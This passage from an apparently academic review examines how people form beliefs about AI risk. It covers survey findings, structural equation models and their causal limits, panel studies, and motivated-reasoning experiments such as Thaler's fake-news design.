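But it may not explain everything. The published correlations imply that if researchers' ratings of likelihood and value were connected only through their ratings of risk and benefit, likelihood and value would correlate at about 0.23, lower than the observed 0.39. Wishful thinking could account for the difference, but so could imprecise ratings of risk and benefit, because each participant answered only one question about each per scenario.

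A third possibility is that people choose to work on what they value and expect to succeed. This would help explain why researchers' average ratings of likelihood and value are higher than the public's. It is less clear that it explains the correlation. Suppose people become AI researchers only if the sum of their likelihood and value ratings is high enough. Researchers who give AI a lower rating for value must then give it a high rating for likelihood, and vice versa. The two ratings would be negatively correlated among researchers, even if they were unrelated in the general population.

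Career choice could still produce a positive correlation if some researchers entered the field out of conviction and others for a job or a thesis topic. The first group would rate both likelihood and value highly, and the second would give more moderate ratings. The sample was varied enough for this, ranging from people with a year or two of experience to recognised authorities.

The data are public, so one could check whether each researcher gave higher likelihoods to the scenarios they liked. That pattern could arise without wishful thinking, because companies and universities put more effort into developments they consider useful, which makes those developments more likely. If researchers were wishful, the developments they liked would happen less often than they expected, and the ones they disliked more often. Testing this requires knowing what happened and having researchers' probabilities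 rather than ratings.

### Personality, worldview and general concern

In an earlier paper, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that predicted how the German public rated AI's risks and benefits. People who said they understood AI and felt ready to use it tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.18) and more benefit (0.27). Older people tended to see more risk (0.20) and less benefit (−0.18). These correlations are weak, and age and gender together explained only about 4% of the variation in perceived risk.

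In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano found that people in the United States who were lonelier or more neurotic tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably. Agreeable people, socially confident people and those who enjoyed technology tended to view it more favourably. The study's 402 participants were recruited online in June 2023, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

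Loneliness and neuroticism are not evidence about AI, so these results suggest that something other than evidence shapes people's attitudes to it. But they reveal little about risk beliefs, because participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Despite the paper's title, they gave no probability of doom. Neurotic people worry more about most things, so they would probably agree more with such statements even if they thought doom was no more likely than other people did.

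Beliefs about the end of the world also predict how people see global risks. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 US adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. Each participant read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as economic, environmental or technological, the last of which included unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risk they read about to be more severe. Those who thought a divine power would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent disaster.

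These relationships remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and conspiratorial thinking, so general anxiety is probably not the whole explanation. People usually hold religious expectations of this kind before they form any opinion about AI, so the expectations could plausibly cause the opinions. Secular expectations are harder to interpret, since someone may think humanity will soon destroy itself because they have concluded that AI is dangerous.

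Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community Driving Safety Concerns*, looked for groups of people with similar patterns of concern. They used answers from 5,255 US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about particular problems, such as biased decisions, misuse of personal information and job losses. Three others covered excitement about AI, trust in it and regulation. Rafe and colleagues applied latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups so that, within each group, one answer no longer helps to predict another. They settled on four groups:

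| Profile | Share of adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Concern varies widely; the most excited about AI and the most trusting |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about all six problems |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about all six; most distrust AI with important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | The highest levels of concern |

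Rafe and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by judgement. Statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, but with five, one group contained only 1.5% of the sample. The groups differ mainly in how much concern people express, rather than in what concerns them. Someone who is very concerned about biased decisions is usually very concerned about job losses too, although the evidence on these two problems has little in common.

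Groups more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other hazards on local roads as bigger problems. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people's worldviews shape how they perceive all kinds of risk. Some people may simply choose stronger answers whatever the question, but that probably isn't the full explanation, because whether people thought AI drives better than humans depended on their trust in AI rather than their level of concern.

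### Trust and perceived risk in China

If trust were a common cause of perceived risk and benefit, people who trusted AI more should see more benefit in it and less risk. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026), which analysed face-to-face interviews with 6,617 adults across China, only partly supports this. It separates a general readiness to trust automated technology, called a trusting stance, from beliefs that such technology is competent, well-intentioned (benevolence) and principled (integrity). The table shows how each predicted perceived benefit and risk, with the others and people's knowledge of AI held constant.

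| Predictor | Coefficient for perceived benefit | Coefficient for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting stance | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Competence | 0.13 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Benevolence | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Integrity | 0.16 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.40 | 0.17 |

People with a more trusting stance saw both more benefit and more risk. Ding and colleagues call this "vigilant trust" and suggest that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it, and so notice both its dangers and its advantages. The coefficients for trusting stance are very small, though, and the one for benefit (0.02) is distinguishable from zero only because the sample is so large.

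Chinese respondents who knew more about AI saw considerably more benefit and somewhat more risk, whereas Germans who felt ready for AI saw less risk. The German measure includes confidence in using AI, which may explain part of the difference. The Chinese result is still a reason to doubt that learning about AI generally reassures people. It also shows that people can think a technology is both useful and dangerous, as they would if they thought it was powerful. Chinese respondents who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI applications, with a correlation of 0.11.

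Benevolence was the only kind of trust associated with both higher perceived benefit and lower perceived risk, as a common cause of an inverse relation between the two would be. It was clearly associated with perceived risk but hardly at all with perceived benefit, so it could explain only a small part of such a relation.

Ding and colleagues excluded more than a third of the 10,294 valid interviews because the respondents had answered "do not know" to key questions. People with no firm opinion about AI may be the most likely to rely on a vague feeling about it, so excluding them could make the influence of such feelings look weaker.

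The format of the questions may also help explain the contrast between Germany and China. The Chinese respondents rated their agreement with statements about both benefits and risks, so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would score high on both. In the German survey, participants marked a position between two opposites. Brauner and colleagues' earlier paper lists these as "low-risk" to "high-risk", "useful" to "useless" and "positive" to "negative". If the questionnaire used that layout, anyone who kept to the right-hand side would have rated AI as risky, useless and bad, which would strengthen the inverse correlation.

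A habit of agreeing with statements cannot explain all of the Chinese results, because people who agreed that automated technology is well-intentioned saw less risk. But one result suggests that the habit played some part. Ding and colleagues' questionnaire included a statement about being wary of automated systems, and people who considered the systems competent should have disagreed with it. After the researchers reversed its scoring, it correlated with the competence statement at only 0.13, and they dropped it from the analysis. Some respondents may have agreed with both statements out of habit, although people could also reasonably be wary of a system because it is competent.

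## Structural equation models and the direction of cause

Many researchers who study attitudes to AI fit their survey data with a structural equation model (SEM), a set of regression equations among measured and unmeasured variables. They usually present the result as a diagram of arrows, such as one from fear to attitude, with a number on each arrow. They estimate the numbers from the data, but in most of this research they choose the directions of the arrows based on their own theory.

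### From questionnaire items to fit indices

Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, fitted an SEM to 159 Americans' answers about the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. Four questionnaire items were about feelings, for example whether the thought of the singularity made people feel good.

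Nobody can observe such a feeling directly, so the researchers treat it as a latent variable, which they infer from what the four answers have in common. Each item's loading is its correlation with the latent variable. If two items have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and nothing else connects them, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The researchers then draw arrows, called paths, between the latent variables. A path of 0.5 from feelings to attitude means that people whose feelings are one standard deviation more positive should have an attitude half a standard deviation more positive, if they are alike on every other variable with an arrow to attitude.

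Any set of paths implies a set of correlations. Suppose the path from feelings to expected consequences is 0.6, the path from expected consequences to attitude is 0.5, and there is no other connection. Feelings and attitude should then correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Software estimates the loadings and paths by matching all the implied correlations as closely as possible to the observed ones.

A statistic called chi-squared (χ²) measures the discrepancy that remains. For a correct model it should be about as large as the model's degrees of freedom (df), which is roughly the number of observed correlations minus the number of coefficients the software was free to choose. Two common fit indices build on this comparison:

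RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df for the model) / (χ² − df for a baseline model)

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of people, N, and lower values are better. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no items correlate, and its best possible value is 1. Researchers often ask for a CFI of at least 0.95, but they disagree about the limit for the RMSEA. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses 0.06, while *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* (Gu and Zhang, 2026) uses 0.10.

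### What good fit does and does not show

Poor fit is a reason to reject a model, but good fit means only that the observed correlations are close to those the model implies. Most of that closeness can come from grouping the items correctly.

Gu and Zhang's survey of 697 people in China about medical AI illustrates this. In their model, arrows run from six ethical concerns to perceived risk, then to trust, attitude and willingness to accept the technology. The model fits well by any usual standard. Its chi-squared of 1,526 with 912 degrees of freedom gives an RMSEA of 0.031, and its CFI is 0.979.

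But before adding the arrows, they fitted a model that only grouped the items into 11 latent variables and let every pair of these correlate freely. Its chi-squared was 1,321 with 890 degrees of freedom. Adding the arrows raised chi-squared by 205 and the degrees of freedom by 22. If the arrows were right, chi-squared should have risen by only about 22. Applying the RMSEA formula to this increase alone gives 0.109, which is above even the lenient limit of 0.10.

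In the model, a person's general readiness to trust medical AI affects their attitude only through their trust in it. This implies a correlation of about 0.555 × 0.608 = 0.34 between readiness and attitude, but the observed correlation was 0.50. An error like this barely changes the overall fit indices, because they average over hundreds of correlations between items. Learning about causes therefore requires checking the fit of the arrows separately, although even a perfect fit there would not show which direction they should point.

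### Feelings about the singularity and attitudes to AI

Coelho and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants' average age was 44, and 61% had no programming skills. They rated AI in general on four pairs of opposites: negative–positive, unfavourable–favourable, bad–good and dangerous–safe. They also rated their agreement with statements about the singularity, which covered fear of it, feelings towards it, four good consequences (such as more jobs) and four bad ones (such as more loneliness). The average attitude towards AI was mildly favourable (4.79 out of 7), and the average for feelings towards the singularity was slightly below the midpoint (2.61 out of 5).

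The table gives the correlations among the five scales.

| | Attitude to AI | Fear | Feelings | Good consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.30 | | | |
| Feelings | 0.57 | −0.58 | | |
| Good consequences | 0.58 | −0.28 | 0.62 | |
| Bad consequences | −0.35 | 0.51 | −0.56 | −0.38 |

In the model, fear and feelings affect the consequences people expect, which in turn affect their attitude. Fear and feelings can also affect attitude directly, as can how much people use AI. The model combines the attitude-first and belief-first accounts, because feelings come first and affect attitude partly through beliefs.

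The total effect of feelings on attitude was 0.794, of which 0.332 went through good consequences. Almost none went through bad consequences, whose path to attitude was not significant. Coelho and colleagues conclude that communicators who want to improve attitudes to AI should address people's fears and feelings.

They describe the fit as good, with a CFI of 0.99 and an RMSEA of 0.092. The 90% confidence interval for the RMSEA runs from 0.082 to 0.103, so the model clearly misses the limit of 0.06 and might not meet the limit of 0.10. A larger problem is that the recommendation depends on the model's arrows pointing in the right causal direction, and the researchers acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot establish causes.

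### Four models that fit the same correlations

A simplified version with only three variables shows why the data cannot settle the direction. Take feelings, good consequences and attitude, with the correlations of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.57 from the table. If attitude is the outcome, a standard regression formula gives the path from feelings to attitude:

(0.57 − 0.62 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.62²) = 0.34

The same method gives 0.37 for the path from consequences to attitude. The path from feelings to consequences is 0.62. Adding the direct path (0.34) to the route through consequences (0.62 × 0.37) gives 0.57, the observed correlation between feelings and attitude.

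Suppose instead that people expect good consequences because they like AI. The path to expected consequences is then 0.34 from attitude and 0.43 from feelings, and the path from feelings to attitude is 0.57. The implied correlation between feelings and consequences is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.34 = 0.62, again exactly as observed. Two other models, one beginning with beliefs and one with a common cause, fit the data equally well.

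| Model | Coefficients | Implied correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings shape expected consequences, and both shape attitude | 0.62, then 0.34 (feelings) and 0.37 (consequences) | 0.62, 0.58, 0.57 |
| Feelings shape attitude, and both shape expected consequences | 0.57, then 0.43 (feelings) and 0.34 (attitude) | 0.62, 0.58, 0.57 |
| Expected consequences shape feelings, and both shape attitude | 0.62, then 0.34 (feelings) and 0.37 (consequences) | 0.62, 0.58, 0.57 |
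| An unmeasured cause shapes all three | 0.78 (feelings), 0.79 (consequences), 0.73 (attitude) | 0.62, 0.58, 0.57 |

Statisticians call these equivalent models. Each has three coefficients to match three correlations, so it has no degrees of freedom and always fits them exactly. A bigger sample would make the estimates of the coefficients more precise but would not favour any of the models.

Leaving out an arrow makes a model testable. If feelings affected attitude only by changing the consequences people expect, the two should correlate at 0.62 × 0.58 = 0.36. The observed correlation of 0.57 is much higher, which counts against this model. It counts equally against the reverse chain, in which attitude affects expected consequences and these affect feelings, because that chain also implies 0.36. Larger models with many degrees of freedom often have equivalents too, which reverse some of the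 arrows but imply the same correlations.

### Why fear seems to improve attitudes

People who were more afraid of the singularity liked AI less, with a correlation of −0.30. But in the structural equation model that Coelho and colleagues fitted, the total effect of fear on attitude towards AI was +0.317. Read literally, this would mean that frightening people about the singularity makes them like AI more.

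The sign changes because the model controls for feelings towards the singularity. Fear and feelings correlate at −0.58, and feelings and attitude at 0.57. If fear had no effect of its own, it would correlate with attitude at −0.58 × 0.57 = −0.33. The observed correlation of −0.30 is slightly weaker than that, so fear gets a small positive coefficient, about 0.05.

An SEM also corrects for measurement error, which strengthens the correlation between fear and feelings. Correcting with the scales' published reliabilities raises the coefficient to about 0.14. The full model also treats the answers as ordered categories instead of numbers and includes more variables, which presumably accounts for the rest of the increase to 0.317.

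The comparison is also strange. Suppose Ruth and Owen report equally lukewarm feelings about the singularity, but Owen is much more afraid of it. He must have some enthusiasm that offsets his fear, or his overall feelings would be worse than hers. This enthusiasm may be why he likes AI.

Chance is another possible explanation. In a sample of 159, a true correlation of −0.40 between fear and attitude could easily be measured as −0.30. With a correlation of −0.40, the simple regression coefficient would have been −0.10 instead of 0.05.

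A similar reversal occurs in the study of medical AI. Perceived risk and attitude were almost uncorrelated (−0.008), but the direct path from risk to attitude was +0.112. People who saw more risk trusted medical AI less, and the path through trust contributes −0.240 × 0.608 = −0.15, so the direct path has to be positive to bring the total back towards zero. Gu and Zhang had predicted a negative direct path. They suggest people may weigh risks against benefits and so think well of a technology they know to be risky, but they advise caution about the result.

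### When cause and effect share the same questions

The attitude scale used by Coelho and colleagues includes the pair "Dangerous–Safe". Someone who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous will score lower on attitude even if they like AI as much as before. If they move their answer on this item from +1 to −3 and don't change the other three, their average falls by one point, or about 0.8 standard deviations. An arrow from risk beliefs to this scale would partly reflect the same belief being measured twice.

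The scales for fear and feelings have the same weakness. One fear item is about concern that AI will become uncontrollable, which is partly a belief about what AI will do. One feelings item is about optimism about the singularity, which is hard to feel without expecting good consequences. The strong link between feelings and expected consequences may be partly due to this overlap.

Similar problems affect other models. Naji, Alzoraiki and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing intention to use AI in business decision making*, surveyed 210 employees in Malaysia's financial industry who had used AI at work. In their model, perceived value had the largest influence on attitude, with a path coefficient of 0.675. To check that their scales measured different things, they compared the correlations between items on different scales with those between items on the same scale. A ratio near 1 means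 the two scales are almost interchangeable. They state that every ratio was below 0.90, but their table gives 0.935 for perceived value and attitude.

This overlap also affects their estimate for risk. Perceived risk and attitude correlate at about −0.33 (the article omits the minus sign, but its path estimates require one). The path from risk to attitude is only −0.087 when perceived value and the other predictors are held constant. But if perceived value largely measures attitude, holding it constant removes most of the differences in attitude that risk could have explained.

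Dropping an overlapping item is an easy remedy, and researchers can report the results with and without it. Asking for probabilities instead of ratings would also help.

Scales with no wording in common can still correlate because the same person fills them in at one sitting and in the same format. Gu and Zhang tested for this by adding a latent variable that affects every item. The model's fit hardly changed, and they concluded that shared method was unlikely to explain most of the results. But the items had loadings of 0.34 to 0.50 on this variable. Taken at face value, those loadings alone would produce correlations of 0.11 to 0.25 between items, whereas perceived risk and trust correlated at only −0.16. A tendency to agree with statements pushes correlations upwards, so it could be hiding a stronger negative link between risk and trust.

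### How researchers choose the direction of the arrows

Naji and colleagues draw their arrow from perceived risk to attitude because they start from theories of technology acceptance, which hold that beliefs shape attitudes. Gu and Zhang work in the same tradition. Both teams say their results show associations and do not prove causes.

Rafe and Das used the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey to ask why some Americans think AI would drive better than a human. In their model, a general orientation towards AI shapes this specific judgement, with a standardised path coefficient of 0.293. The influence could also plausibly run the other way, since someone might warm to AI in general after reading that driverless cars crash less often. The direction is even harder to establish because the scale for general orientation includes whether people expect AI to harm them personally and how concerned they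 are about biased decisions.

The studies differ in the arrows they draw, but each takes its directions from earlier theory or research.

| Study | Respondents | Direction of the arrows | Basis for the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho and colleagues | 159 Americans | Feelings → expected consequences → attitude | The affect heuristic and theories of how beliefs form attitudes |
| Naji and colleagues | 210 finance employees in Malaysia | Perceived risk → attitude → intention to use AI | Theories of technology acceptance |
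| Gu and Zhang | 697 people in China | Perceived risk → trust → attitude → acceptance | Earlier research on technology acceptance |
| Bullock and colleagues | 1,099 US adults | Perceived risk and trust → support for regulation | Earlier research on support for policies |
| Rafe and Das | 5,410 US adults | Concern about local driving → general orientation → judgement of AI driving | The affect heuristic and other theories of risk |

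Rafe and Das did test one causal path in reverse. In their main model, concern about bad driving in the community makes people less favourable to AI, which makes them doubt AI's driving, with an indirect effect of −0.023. When they instead let how favourable people are to AI affect their concern about driving, the indirect effect shrank to −0.003. They take this roughly eightfold difference as support for their original direction.

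The larger indirect effect in the original model doesn't support either direction of influence between concern and orientation. An indirect effect is the product of two paths, and the link between concern and orientation (about −0.07) appears in both products. The other path is 0.293 in the original model, where it runs from orientation to the judgement of AI driving, and about 0.03 in the reversed model, where it runs from concern to that judgement. The original product would therefore be larger whichever way concern and orientation influenced each other.

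Their other checks were more informative. The indirect effect would disappear if a common cause produced a correlation of only −0.02 between the unexplained parts of orientation and the driving judgement. General pessimism could easily produce a correlation of that size.

### Trust and risk in studies of genetically modified food

Researchers on genetically modified food faced the same problem two decades earlier. Many assumed that trust in regulators lowers perceived risk and that lower perceived risk makes people accept the food. The rival view, called associationist, is that people's answers about trust, risk and acceptance all express their general evaluation of the food.

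Poortinga and Pidgeon, whose British data favoured the rival view, also found that affect accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common. We would expect this if a general evaluation produced the specific judgements. It could also happen if people built their evaluation out of those judgements, because a summary of several answers shares a lot with each of them.

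Boecker and Nocella, in *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception*, reached a similar conclusion from consumer surveys in Italy and Germany. They also object to the causal chain on conceptual grounds, because trust matters to a decision only if the person already sees some risk. Someone who considers modified maize harmless doesn't need to trust the regulator. These studies give reasons to doubt that trust causes perceived risk, but they don't show whether the general evaluation began as a feeling or a belief.

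### Surveys that follow the same people over time

A panel survey questions the same people more than once, so researchers can use the order of events. In a cross-lagged model, they predict each variable from the earlier values of both:

attitude now = a × earlier attitude + b × earlier risk belief

risk belief now = c × earlier risk belief + d × earlier attitude

If believing AI is riskier makes people like it less, b should be negative. If liking AI makes people think it safer, d should be negative. Without the earlier value of each outcome in the model, an old correlation between attitude and risk belief would look like a new influence.

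The only panel study found on AI that tests influences of this kind measured trust, not perceived risk. *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI* (Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed employees from various US industries three times about three kinds of trust. Calculative trust rests on weighing gains and losses, cognitive trust on judging a system competent and reliable, and affective trust on an emotional bond. Calculative trust predicted later cognitive trust, which predicted later affective trust. Influence also seemed to run in reverse, from affective to cognitive trust and from cognitive to calculative trust. If attitudes and risk beliefs also influence each other, neither the attitude-first nor the belief-first account is right on its own.

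But cross-lagged models can suggest mutual influence where there is none. Suppose each person has a fixed level of optimism that correlates at 0.7 with their attitude and −0.7 with their risk belief in every survey, and nothing else connects the answers. Every correlation between the answers is 0.49 or −0.49. The cross-lagged model gives −0.33 for both b and d, although neither variable affects the other. With three or more surveys, researchers can estimate each person's stable level separately and test whether a temporary rise in one variable comes before a change in the other.

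Uneven measurement can also distort d. If a survey asks one vague question about risk beliefs and four clear ones about attitude, the earlier risk answer is a poor record of what people believed. Their earlier attitude answers supply some of the missing information, so d moves away from zero even if attitude has no influence.

The interval between surveys matters too. According to the affect heuristic, a feeling influences a judgement within seconds. By the time of a second survey six months later, attitude and risk belief may have settled into a new balance, in which case the data would not show which changed first.

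### The panels around Fukushima

Surveying the same people before and after a sudden event can help, because it shows how their views changed. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) draws on surveys of the same 790 people in Switzerland, taken five months before the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and again just after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust had fallen, and people saw both the risks and the benefits of nuclear power more negatively.

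People's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterwards, and the relations among trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance remained much the same. Visschers and Siegrist infer that the benefits still mattered to the public, and that discussing them would be the most promising way to affect acceptance. But they assume in their model that trust shapes perceived risk and benefit, and that these shape acceptance. The stable correlations are equally compatible with causation in the opposite direction. If people rated the benefits of nuclear power highly because they already accepted it, telling them more about the benefits might have little effect on acceptance.

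Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, added a third survey in October 2011, about half a year after the accident, and 463 people answered all three. A later survey is useful because fear may fade sooner than a revised belief. If attitudes recovered while people's probability estimates for an accident stayed high, the feeling and the belief would have changed separately. Researchers could run the same test after an incident such as the Hugging Face hack, but only if they had asked people for their probability estimates beforehand.

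### Instruments and experiments

An instrument changes one variable, affects a second only through that change, and is unrelated to any common cause of the two. Suppose a random half of a sample reads a report that raises the probability they give to an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and their attitude to AI falls by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. If the report affects attitude only by changing the probability, each percentage point increase lowers attitude by 0.02 points.

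Good instruments are hard to find in existing surveys. Coelho and colleagues' model may contain one, because it assumes that using AI affects attitude but not expected consequences. AI use correlated at 0.09 with feelings and 0.23 with attitude. In the simplified three-variable example, use should correlate with expecting good consequences at only about 0.06 if expected consequences shape attitude, and at about 0.12 if attitude shapes expected consequences.

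The observed correlation was 0.18, which is closer to the second prediction. But with 159 people, chance could shift it by about 0.15 either way. The assumption is also doubtful, since people who use AI learn what it can do and may revise their expectations.

Experimenters can create an instrument by randomly assigning people to conditions, but they lose much of its advantage if their model starts from something people report. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use versions of a financial advice system that were more or less human-like. Their model starts from how human-like each person found the system. In the model, this perception raises trust, and trust lowers the perceived risk of following the advice.

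Reani and colleagues made this choice because two people can see the same design and find it human-like to different degrees. But people who already liked AI may have found the system more human, trusted it more and considered its advice safer. Random assignment rules out that explanation only for comparisons between versions. Even if risk ratings differed between versions, that would not show that trust caused the difference, because the design might affect perceived risk in other ways.

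A European experiment on genetically modified food came closer to testing the direction of cause. In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) first measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. They then gave people information about modified beer or yoghurt, or about genetic modification in general, and attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. If trust shaped attitudes, people should have responded more to a source they trusted.

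The identity and perceived qualities of the source contributed very little to attitude change, and people's attitudes to the food seemed to determine how much they trusted the source. This is better evidence than a single survey can give, because the researchers recorded attitudes before anyone had a source to judge.

However, the information had little effect on attitudes in any condition. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how trust affects responses to a persuasive message, and it does not show whether a large change in risk beliefs would have changed attitudes. To test this for AI, an experiment has to use information strong enough to change people's risk beliefs.

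## How beliefs about AI risk respond to evidence and argument

Researchers have shown people headlines, social media posts and a public lecture about AI risk and recorded how their answers changed. The results are hard to interpret because a person who dismisses an unwelcome warning may be protecting a belief they like, or may have good reason to doubt its source.

### Bias and reasonable distrust

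Suppose a research institute that Ruth and Owen have never heard of announces that the world is heading for an AI catastrophe. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute always announces the truth, and a 50% chance that it flips a coin to decide whether to announce a catastrophe or an all-clear. If the catastrophe is coming, the probability of this announcement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If it is not coming, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The likelihood ratio is 3, so Ruth's probability of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 3% and Owen's from 20% to 43%, just as they did after the report on the Hugging Face hack.

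The first warning also makes Ruth and Owen trust the institute less. Ruth considered the catastrophe very unlikely, so she thinks a reliable institute would almost certainly have announced the opposite. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the institute is reliable falls from 50% to 2%, while Owen's falls only to 29%. If the institute then warns of an unrelated danger, that warning should multiply Ruth's odds of the danger by about 1.04 and Owen's by about 1.8. Someone who saw only their responses to the second warning might think Ruth was ignoring evidence because she disliked it, even though she had updated correctly.

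Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argued that most studies of opinion on climate change cannot distinguish people who are defending a conclusion from people who want to be accurate but find different sources credible. In a typical study, people who doubt that humans are warming the planet rate the evidence for it as weak, or change their minds less after reading it. Either motive could produce this result. The difference matters to anyone trying to inform the public, because people who want to be accurate should respond to the same evidence from a source they trust, whereas people defending a conclusion would probably find fault with that source too.

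Measuring trust in the source only partly helps, because people may distrust it as a result of earlier motivated reasoning. If Ruth had given the catastrophe a probability of only 1% because she enjoys AI products, her distrust of the institute would follow correctly from that biased estimate.

### A message that should change nobody's mind

The economist Michael Thaler avoided the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. He used questions with numerical answers that people had political reasons to care about. For example, he told people that the US rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million before Barack Obama became president, and asked them for the rate at the end of his presidency. Republicans might prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one.

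Each person first gave their median, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below that number. The message came from a source chosen at random, either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. People did not know which source had sent it and had to state the probability that it was True News. Thaler paid people more, on average, for accurate answers.

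Suppose the message is "greater". True News would send it if the answer was above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer was below 50. The person has just given each of these a 50% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1. It is also 1 for the message "less". Prior beliefs about crime cannot make one message more credible than the other, because the person's median already reflects them.

Thaler's model of motivated reasoning adds a third factor to Bayes' rule:

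posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is above 1 if the person wants the message to be true and below 1 if they want it to be false. Since the likelihood ratio is 1, any difference in how much people trust the two messages must come from the motive factor or a flaw in the method.

In June 2018, 987 Americans completed the experiment online and passed its attention checks. The 897 who preferred one party to the other rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference was significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the country, fell in between. A preregistered replication a year later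 confirmed the main results.

The average probability was about 57%, so the 9-point gap corresponds roughly to 62% for a welcome message and 53% for an unwelcome one. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.45, which is small compared with the factor of 25 between Ruth's odds and Owen's. But if two people with opposite motives heard nine messages, and their odds diverged by a factor of 1.45 each time, they would end up about as far apart as Ruth and Owen. Nobody has shown that the distortion accumulates in this way.

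People also trusted false messages on political topics more than true ones, by 6 points. Thaler had predicted this, because someone whose motives had already pushed their guess too high would want to believe that the answer was higher still, and a message saying so would be false. Half of the participants could revise their guesses after the message, and they moved away from the average guess more readily than towards it. The messages therefore increased disagreement, although they contained no information.

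An alternative explanation, which is hard to exclude, is that people guessed hastily, then thought harder when the message appeared and remembered facts that favoured their party. In that case, their first answer was not their real median. However, they spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which counts against this explanation.

### Adapting the test to AI risk

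Thaler's topics did not include AI, and nobody appears to have used his design to study AI risk. The design requires questions with known answers, so it could not test beliefs about the probability of extinction directly, but it could test beliefs about related facts. For example, in a 2023 survey, the median probability that AI researchers gave for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. An experimenter could ask Ruth and Owen to guess that figure, tell each of them that the answer was higher or lower than their guess, and ask whether the message was genuine.

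The results would also show what people want to believe. We can fairly safely assume that Republicans prefer answers that suit Republicans, but Owen's preference is less obvious. He presumably hopes to survive, which would make him readier to believe that researchers see little danger. But he may also want experts to agree with him, particularly if he has argued publicly that AI is dangerous. If he trusted "higher" more than "lower", the wish to be right would be the stronger motive.

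Under the affect heuristic, a frightened person judges a risk to be high because that fits how they feel, even though they want it to be low. Their fear and their wish could then push their estimate in opposite directions and cancel out, leaving no visible effect. A version for AI risk should therefore ask people how they feel about AI as well as which answer they want to be true.

Intelligence may not protect people from these distortions. *Sorting Fact from Fiction*, a 2026 study of how people judge news, found that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their views. But the study also found that higher ability made motivated reasoning stronger on some topics. People also showed more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones, which is a reason to expect it in judgements of AI risk.

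Evidence can still change firmly held beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with an AI chatbot reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The reason persuaded participants gave most often was the chatbot's factual arguments. Participants who had little trust in AI also changed their minds considerably. In earlier experiments, the effect had lasted two months and was about as large when people thought they were talking to a human expert. However, the study could detect only large differences between versions of the conversation, so trust may still have contributed a little. AI risk may be harder to argue about than conspiracy theories, because a chatbot can check many claims about a past event but not a forecast for 2050.

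### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on persuasion about AI risk used news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. Its three preregistered experiments ran between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

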